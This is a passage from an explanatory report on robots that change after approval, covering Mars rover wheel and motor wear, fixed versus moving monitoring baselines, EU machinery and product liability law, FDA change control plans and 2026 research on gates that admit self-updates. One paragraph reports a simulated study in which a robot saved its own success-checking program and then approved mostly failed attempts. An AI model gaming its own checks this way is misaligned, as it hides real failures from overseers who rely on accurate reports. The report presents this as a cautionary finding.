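The benefit on Mars is harder to measure because Curiosity has no force sensors on its wheels. Toupet and colleagues compared motor currents over 3.6 km before and after the change and reported that they fell by 18.7 percent. However, their averages for the six individual wheels fell by only about 7 percent, and the terrain had changed. Over more similar terrain, 1 km before the change and 1 km after it, the reduction was 8.3 percent, even though the later stretch was steeper. A benefit of 7 or 8 percent therefore seems more likely than nearly 19 percent.

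Cracks grew 29 to 82 percent more slowly on three of the four wheels the team measured, and slightly faster on the fourth. Rankin and colleagues caution that easier terrain may explain some of the improvement.

### Measuring the wheels' remaining life

As of 2021, Curiosity photographed its wheels after every kilometer it drove. It took pictures in five positions, rolling forward a little each time to expose a new part of each wheel, which took at least two hours. The team turned traction control off so that all the wheels rotated by the same amount (see also JPL's *An Algorithm Helps Protect Mars Curiosity's Wheels*, 2017). Engineers then spent one to two weeks measuring the cracks.

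To interpret the measurements, JPL drove test wheels to failure on Earth. Rankin and colleagues give these thresholds for a single wheel:

| Wear | What it means |
|---|---|
| Cracks across 70% of the inner skin on both sides of a grouser | That grouser is at risk of breaking |
| 3 broken grousers | The wheel has used 60% of its life |
| 14 broken grousers | Time to decide whether to remove the wheel's inner part |
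| All 19 grousers broken | Driving performance begins to suffer |

IEEE Spectrum's *If Necessary, Mars Rover Curiosity Could Rip Its Own Wheels Off* explains that a loose inner section of a wheel could hit the cables to the motors. The rover could break off that section and drive on the remaining rim. JPL has already tested this configuration on Scarecrow, as *Rimmed Wheel Performance on the Mars Science Laboratory Scarecrow Rover* describes, so it has evidence about how a rover drives with damage that Curiosity doesn't have yet.

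The thresholds are a rough guide. On average, the test wheels had 3,200 mm of cracks when the third grouser broke. In August 2021, Curiosity's left middle wheel had three broken grousers with 2,950 mm of cracks, while its left front wheel had none with 3,341 mm. Based on the tests, the third grouser would be expected to break 3.6 km after the first, but on the left middle wheel it took 9.2 km. JPL stopped using a model that predicted damage from terrain type because the real damage was consistently lower. Both predictions erred on the safe side, but overly pessimistic forecasts can still keep a mission away from places it could have explored.

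Curiosity's left middle wheel had five broken grousers by June 2022, according to a NASA release quoted in Behind the Black's *A major update from Curiosity's science team*. The same blog's *More wheel damage detected on Curiosity* compares images from September 2024 and April 2025, but this is a blogger's reading rather than an engineering assessment.

In July 2026, new images showed serious wear (Tingley, 2026, *Curiosity Mars rover inspects cracked wheel*). NASA said the rover could keep operating (Ingrassia, 2026, *Asi lucen las ruedas del rover Curiosity de la NASA*). On November 30, *Curiosity Mars Rover* (David, 2026) described recent footage that appears to show a piece of metal coming off a wheel. None of the three sources gives a new count of broken grousers, so it is unclear how close the wheel is to 14.

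### Fixed and moving baselines

Gradual wear is hard to detect because each change can be smaller than the normal variation in the measurements. Rankin and colleagues found that measurements of the same crack differ by about 1.5 mm on average. If a crack grows by 1 mm between inspections, comparing two consecutive sets of images may not reveal the growth, but after 20 inspections the crack will be 20 mm longer.

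An automatic monitor can have the same problem if its baseline keeps updating. Suppose a healthy wheel motor draws 0.300 amperes, and wear adds 0.002 amperes with each drive. The alarm goes off when the current is more than 10 percent above the baseline. A fixed baseline stays at 0.300 amperes, while a moving baseline is the average current over the previous ten drives.

| Drives since new | Current | Above fixed baseline | Above moving baseline |
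|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.332 A | 10.7% (alarm) | 3.4% |
| 50 | 0.400 A | 33% (alarm) | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.500 A | 67% (alarm) | 2.2% |

The moving baseline always lags the current by 0.011 amperes, so its alarm never goes off. As the motor gets worse, the baseline rises with the current, so this gap becomes a smaller percentage of the baseline.

A fixed baseline can become outdated too. If new driving software lowers the normal current by 8 percent, to 0.276 amperes, the alarm at 0.330 will go off only after a rise of almost 20 percent. The limit may also become unsafe, because as the skin around a grouser cracks, the grouser carries more of the load, and a force that was harmless to a new wheel may break a worn one.

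JPL engineers compare each set of images of Curiosity's wheels with the previous set to find sudden changes. They also compare the total crack length in the wheels with that of a test wheel that JPL drove to failure. The test wheel's record doesn't change as Curiosity's wheels wear.

The newer rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a force sensor in its arm that the team checks against fixed error limits about twice per Martian year. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the sensor began to drift in 2022. The team recalibrated it in August 2023, and it has been stable since. When harmless forces repeatedly stopped the arm during folding and unfolding, the team raised the force limits, but based the new ones on the arm's structural strength. Limits based on recent readings could have drifted along with the arm.

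### Perseverance's motors and brakes

Perseverance's wheels have skin more than twice as thick as Curiosity's, so engineers have focused more on its motors and brakes. JPL designed the rover to drive 20 km and originally tested the motors for 40 km. By December 2025, it had driven more than 42 km, and a possible mission to collect its samples could require it to drive a total of 100 km.

JPL ran the same kinds of motors that Perseverance uses on Earth for the equivalent of 150 km. *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) reports that JPL certified the rover's motors for at least another 60 km and concluded that nearly all of the rover's subsystems could operate until at least 2031. The new tests cover 1.5 times the planned distance, while the original tests covered twice the planned distance, so the margin is smaller. The tests show how long such motors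 can last, but they don't measure the wear on the motors on Mars.

IFLScience's *Perseverance Just Completed a Marathon on Mars* reports that brake tests were still under way in 2026. Maimone and colleagues explain that Perseverance had been using its brakes much more than engineers had modeled. When the rover wakes up, its motors can twist slightly while the brakes are still engaged, scraping the brake teeth. Since September 2025, the rover has short-circuited the motors as it releases the brakes for the first drive of the day, which helps hold the motors still. It does this only when safely parked, because the wheels might roll on a steep slope.

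### Time, engineers and a spare rover

Human revalidation works for these rovers because they move slowly and can usually wait safely. Opportunity could stand still for six weeks. The drone in the earlier example had about 0.15 seconds to detect a lost rotor, so any testing has to happen before the flight.

Even careful revision can introduce new faults. After JPL changed some of Perseverance's settings to prevent abrupt braking, the steering motors began to draw too much current on easy ground. With the new settings, the software no longer tracked the motors' movement for long enough after releasing them, so it later controlled them poorly. Because the rover was parked, the engineers had time to find the cause, and they solved the problem by extending the tracking time to 120 seconds.

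Testing can also be delayed when the test rover is unavailable. JPL removed some motors from Perseverance's full-scale test vehicle to test their lifespan, which left the vehicle unable to drive for months. When new driving software was ready in August 2025, the team uploaded it but kept the untested features turned off. Some tests of those features were still unfinished when Maimone and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper. During the period the paper covers, 25 members of the robotics team left, and JPL replaced only 40 percent of them because of budget cuts.

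Investigating each fault individually would be too expensive for a large fleet. If 10,000 delivery robots each had one unusual fault a year, and each fault took an engineer a week to investigate, the company would need more than 200 full-time engineers. It could reduce the work by testing common kinds of damage in advance, as JPL did with the wheel rims, and approving a single response for all robots with the same fault. A robot with any other damage would have to stay parked until someone could examine it.

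## Rules for machines that change after approval

JPL operates its rovers and owns a test vehicle, so it can test each change to a rover before uploading it. A commercial robot's safety approval is based on the machine as the manufacturer sold it. If the robot later revises its self-model, someone has to decide whether that approval still holds and who is responsible for the new behavior.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

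The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, addresses machines that change themselves. Before selling a machine in the EU, a manufacturer has to assess its risks, show that it meets a list of health and safety requirements, and sign a declaration of conformity. The Regulation covers an arm or a four-legged robot sold to a factory, but not the drones or most of the experimental robots in the earlier sections, because it excludes aircraft and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

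The Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. In January 2026, CECIMO asked for its cybersecurity provisions to be delayed, in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), but EUROGIP's August account, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), still gives the original date.

The European Union has since amended the Machinery Regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026. Without the amendment, machines with AI safety functions would have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP points out that the effect will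 depend on what the Commission writes, and that the existing safety requirements apply in full until then.

### Requirements for self-evolving behavior

The Regulation uses "self-evolving behaviour" for the behaviour of machines that change through learning, but the phrase isn't among the 38 terms it defines. An arm that uses machine learning to re-estimate its link lengths seems to qualify, but a walking policy with fixed weights, whose behaviour changes with its recent history, is harder to classify.

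The strictest rules concern safety functions, which reduce a risk and whose failure could increase it. A light curtain, for example, stops a robot when someone walks through the beam. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that need an outside assessment, and two of them involve learning. One is safety components, sold separately, whose self-evolving behavior relies on machine learning. The other is machines with a self-evolving safety function of this kind built in.

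The outside assessor, called a notified body, can examine a sample of the product, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check an individual machine. For machines outside the listed categories, the manufacturer does the assessment itself.

Annex III of the Regulation contains the technical requirements. The ones that matter most for a robot that revises its self-model are:

- The risk assessment has to cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them at the time of sale.
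- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. A log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload.
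- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

The recording duty covers only decisions by safety systems, so a revised self-model used just to plan motion may go unrecorded. After an accident, investigators would then have a record of the light curtain's decisions but not the self-model that led the arm to move the wrong way.

### One bent arm, two designs

In the first section's example, a collision bent an arm's 0.4 m outer link by 15 degrees, which left the tip 10.4 cm from where the old self-model predicts. Suppose the arm uses camera images of itself to re-estimate its geometry, then goes back to work.

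In one design, the arm works behind a light curtain that cuts its power when a person enters. The curtain never uses the self-model. The new geometry affects only the motion controller, which performs no safety function, so the manufacturer can do its own assessment of the machine. If the update is wrong, the arm may ruin a part or hit its workbench, but it should stop before anyone can reach it.

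In the other design, people share the space with the arm, and software stops it when they come too close. A common method, from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016), adds up everything that can shrink the gap before the arm has stopped. For example:

| Contribution | Distance |
|---|---|
| Person walks at 1.6 m/s for 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Arm moves at 1 m/s during its 0.1 s reaction time | 0.10 m |
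| Arm brakes for 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Allowance for sensor error and an outstretched hand | 0.10 m |
| Uncertainty in the arm's own position | 0.01 m |
| **Gap at which the arm must start to stop** | **1.00 m** |

The software calculates the gap from the self-model. If the self-model still has the old geometry, the real gap can be 10.4 cm smaller than the calculated one, which uses up nearly all of the last two allowances. If an update wrongly shows the link bent 15 degrees to the other side, the error doubles to 20.7 cm. The arm would then start to stop when the real gap was 0.79 m, although the arm and the person can close 0.89 m between them before the arm stops.

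Here the learned geometry is part of a safety function, so a notified body must assess the design. Even if the two arms run identical learning software, their legal treatment depends on whether a person's safety relies on its output.

The distinction is sensible, but a fixed safety function can still depend on the body. Suppose mechanical stops at the shoulder and elbow keep both links from swinging past a line beside a walkway. The collision does not change the stops, and software cannot override them. But with the link bent, the tip can cross the line by 0.4 sin 15°, or 10.4 cm, so the arm can leave its defined movement space while every joint is within its limits. A light curtain along the walkway would still work because it detects the person, whatever the arm's shape.

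Neither design would protect people from a part that flew off a cracked link.

### When a change makes someone else the manufacturer

A change counts as a "substantial modification" under the Regulation only if it is made physically or digitally after the machine's sale or first use, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

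Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer and has to assess the machine again. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

| Change to the arm | Substantial modification? | Responsible for conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in program updates the geometry within a range the manufacturer planned for | No | Original manufacturer |
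| Contractor adds a self-modeling program, and the arm now needs a light curtain wired into its safety controls | Yes | Contractor |
| Contractor adds the same program, but the arm needs no new protection | Probably not | Original manufacturer, for the arm as sold |

In the top row, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the change was "planned". A manufacturer that announces in advance that its arm will relearn its geometry does not need a new assessment each time the arm does so, but its original risk assessment must cover the hazards of relearning. For a learned motion controller, though, the manufacturer does that assessment itself, and a vague plan could cover almost any change.

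The definition is also written for changes made by a person. When a robot adapts by itself, no person starts the change, and the collision that triggers it is an accident rather than an obvious modification. The most natural reading is that the manufacturer that built in the ability to adapt remains responsible. If it has reason to believe that the machines it sold don't conform, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. If they are dangerous, it must also inform the authorities.

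A 2009 EU directive on work equipment also requires employers to have equipment inspected by a competent person after accidents that could make it unsafe. A robot that hits something, recalibrates for a minute and resumes work would be back in use without that inspection. For a factory arm, the simplest way to comply after a serious collision is to keep it stopped until it has been inspected.

Compensation falls under a separate law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if the defect came from software or updates under its control. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the records that the Machinery Regulation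 doesn't require.

### Robot standards and aviation

Manufacturers usually show that they meet a general law by following technical standards. ISO published the current edition of its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including work alongside people. Engineers who follow the standard specify each safety function and how reliable it must be before the robot goes into use. The standard has no procedure for approving a safety function that keeps learning.

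Legged robots have a more basic problem, which is that an emergency stop that cuts the motors makes a balancing robot fall, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In 2025 an ISO working group was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. The same year, an IEEE study group on humanoids identified stability as a main gap in existing standards. A standard for humanoids that have relearned their bodies is probably some way off, because there is not yet an agreed way to stop even an intact one safely.

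Aviation regulators have been more explicit about learning. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. The paper is guidance, not law. EASA began turning its work on AI into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation. The roadmap is a plan for future work that starts with learned AI.

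The network on NASA's F-15 would count as learning AI because its weights changed in flight. A drone policy with frozen weights would count as learned AI, even if it flew very differently after losing a rotor. Freezing the weights gives regulators a fixed policy to examine, but regulators would still have to ask for tests on damaged aircraft. The runtime assurance approach in ASTM F3269 is another option.

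### Approving a change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress authorized predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

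A plan has three parts: a description of the intended modifications, the methods the manufacturer will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the manufacturer of a program that finds tumors in scans from two types of scanner might plan to retrain it for a third type, and commit in advance to the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate. Using the program to diagnose a different disease would fall outside the plan.

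The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that its developer specified at the original assessment are not substantial modifications. But that rule isn't among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation under the July 2026 amendment. Machine makers will have to rely on the older wording about changes "foreseen or planned" by the manufacturer, which doesn't specify what a plan must contain.

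A robot version would need more detail. For the bent arm, a plan might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted damage | Second link bent by up to 3 degrees, no visible crack, normal motor currents |
| Allowed model changes | Angle and length of that link, but nothing in the safety functions |
| Limits during testing | Nobody in the cell, tip speed below 250 mm/s |
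| Acceptance tests | 300 random poses, each within 5 mm on a separate camera, then holding 125 percent of the maximum load |
| Limits afterward | Half the normal load until a technician has inspected the arm |
| If any test fails | Put down the load, apply the brakes and call a technician |
| Records | Old and new models, test results, and the time of each change |

The 15-degree bend is outside this plan, so the arm would stay stopped. A 3-degree bend moves the tip by about 2.1 cm, which the new model could correct for. The load test matters because a program that can represent only bends might model a cracked link as a slightly bent one and pass all 300 poses.

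The FDA's approach relies on the old version being safe to restore. If a retrained scan reader performs badly, the maker can reinstall the previous program and get back exactly what it had. But reinstalling a damaged robot's old self-model doesn't repair its body. On the arm with the 3-degree bend, it would bring back the 2.1 cm error. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise note that restoring an earlier control policy can't reverse a mechanical fault. The final fallback in a robot's plan should therefore be a physical condition, such as being unloaded with the brakes on, rather than a software version. Even after a repair, the old model needs testing again before use.

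Another difference is that a medical software company can spend months on its tests, while a drone that loses a rotor has no time to run any. The drone's manufacturer would have to run the acceptance tests in advance, across the whole range of permitted damage, and the plan would only specify which tested response the drone should use.

### Research on revalidation

Several papers from 2026 propose ways for robots that improve after deployment to check their own changes. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of a robot that relearns its body. It describes KnowBody, a program that lets a general-purpose AI model control a real robot arm with the help of an explicit, partial body model. KnowBody learns rules from experience, and each rule lists the parts of the body model it depends on.

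Suppose the program has learned that an object stays put when the finger stops at least 10 mm short of it, then discovers that the finger is 8 mm longer than in the body model. A gap recorded as 12 mm was really 4 mm, so the 10 mm threshold is based on wrong measurements. KnowBody recalculates the gaps from the original records, adjusts the rule and doesn't use the rule again until it passes a check on new data. Rules that don't depend on the finger stay in use. KnowBody can suspend a rule as soon as there is evidence against it, but a revised body model takes effect only after it has been validated and the current task has ended. The limits on the arm's motion never change.

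The recalculation is suitable when the robot's model is corrected but its body has not changed. If a collision bends a finger, the old records describe the finger's previous shape, and applying the new geometry to them would introduce errors. Lou and colleagues treat a changed installation as a new configuration for this reason, and a bent finger should presumably be treated the same way.

The arm completed 12 of 16 tasks with KnowBody and 4 of 16 without it, but the researchers turned off updates between trials for that comparison. With updates on, the AI model made 29 to 53 percent fewer decisions in the fifth successful attempt than in the first. None of these tests involved damage or measured whether withholding outdated rules prevented an accident.

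*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of the acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether an update may run. In one simulated study, an AI agent kept revising the software around a robot's controller. Accepting every revision made the robot worse within a few rounds, while accepting only revisions that beat the current version raised success on new tasks from 51 to 67 percent. In another, updating only after a verified improvement gave 73.8 percent success, compared with 65.8 percent for updating on a fixed schedule.

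These gates selected for task success, so they could admit a faster robot that hits people harder. A gate also depends on an accurate check of the results. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated experiment in which a robot saved its own program for checking success. Of the 699 later attempts the program approved, about 91 percent had failed. The robot ended with a success rate of 4.6 percent, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

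A stricter gate can also limit learning. In a simple synthetic pushing task, one cautious statistical test rejected every update, while another accepted 31.6 percent after 2,000 trials per stage. In separate runs, a robot learned better when it accepted every update than when it used either gate. That result is reasonable in a simulation, where mistakes do no harm, but it shows why developers may be tempted to loosen a gate.

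### Proposals without safety tests

Most proposals on change control are recommendations. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for an impact analysis after each safety-relevant change, followed by targeted tests for small changes and a new evaluation of the whole system for large ones. Under its grading scheme, a robot could also lose its trust level when its configuration changes. Luo and colleagues suggest recording which version of each component a safety check covered and marking the check as out of date when that version changes. On the bent arm, a new link angle would invalidate the collision checks, the separation distance and the joint stops beside the walkway, but not a test of the emergency-stop wiring.

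Zhou and colleagues separate accepting an update, which means keeping it for later use, from releasing it, which means allowing it to control a physical robot under stated conditions. They also show how risk builds up over repeated changes. If update k has a chance of at most δₖ of causing a safety violation, the chance of at least one violation over all the updates is at most

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ

An arm that relearns its geometry 50 times, with a risk of up to 0.1 percent each time, could have a total risk of up to 5 percent. To guarantee a total below 1 percent this way, the risk from each update would have to stay below 0.02 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence from trials alone would take nearly 15,000 trials without a failure for each update. No robot could run that many trials after a collision, so most of the evidence has to come from limits that hold for every update.

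*RegenHarness* (2026) includes limits of this kind. Hardware limits, force guards and emergency stops stay outside the AI model's control. A planner can add restrictions but can't remove those set by a lower safety layer. No action can proceed if safety-critical information is missing. According to Luo and colleagues, its developers have run it on a real four-legged robot, but they documented how the software operates and didn't measure any gain from revising it.

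Changes to the body get the least attention, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude from their survey of humanoids that current safeguards largely overlook them. A gate that compares two versions of a controller usually relies on the assumption that both will run on the same body, which is false after damage.

### Fixed limits or approved adaptation

Fixed limits have the advantage that engineers can test them once. A light curtain works the same way however many times the arm behind it relearns its geometry, and an inspector doesn't have to understand the learning software. Manufacturers also have a practical reason to keep learning out of safety functions, because doing so lets them avoid assessment by a notified body. Fixed limits are probably the right choice for most factory arms, since stopping the arm costs little and a technician is nearby.

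Fixed limits can fail when damage changes what they mean, as with the joint stops, or when there is no safe way to stop. If a rule allowed only the approved controller, a drone that lost a rotor would crash. A worn brake or a bent link can also take a machine outside its approval without triggering any rule about modifications.

Approving an adaptation plan in advance would force the manufacturer to state which damage the robot can handle, and a regulator could check that claim before sale by deliberately causing faults. The danger is that the approval could end up covering whatever the software does later. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring narrow damage limits, acceptance tests that don't use the robot's self-model, and a safe physical state for the robot to enter after any failed test. If a manufacturer can't name such a state, as with a drone over a crowd, the plan should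 also restrict where the robot may operate, even when it is undamaged.
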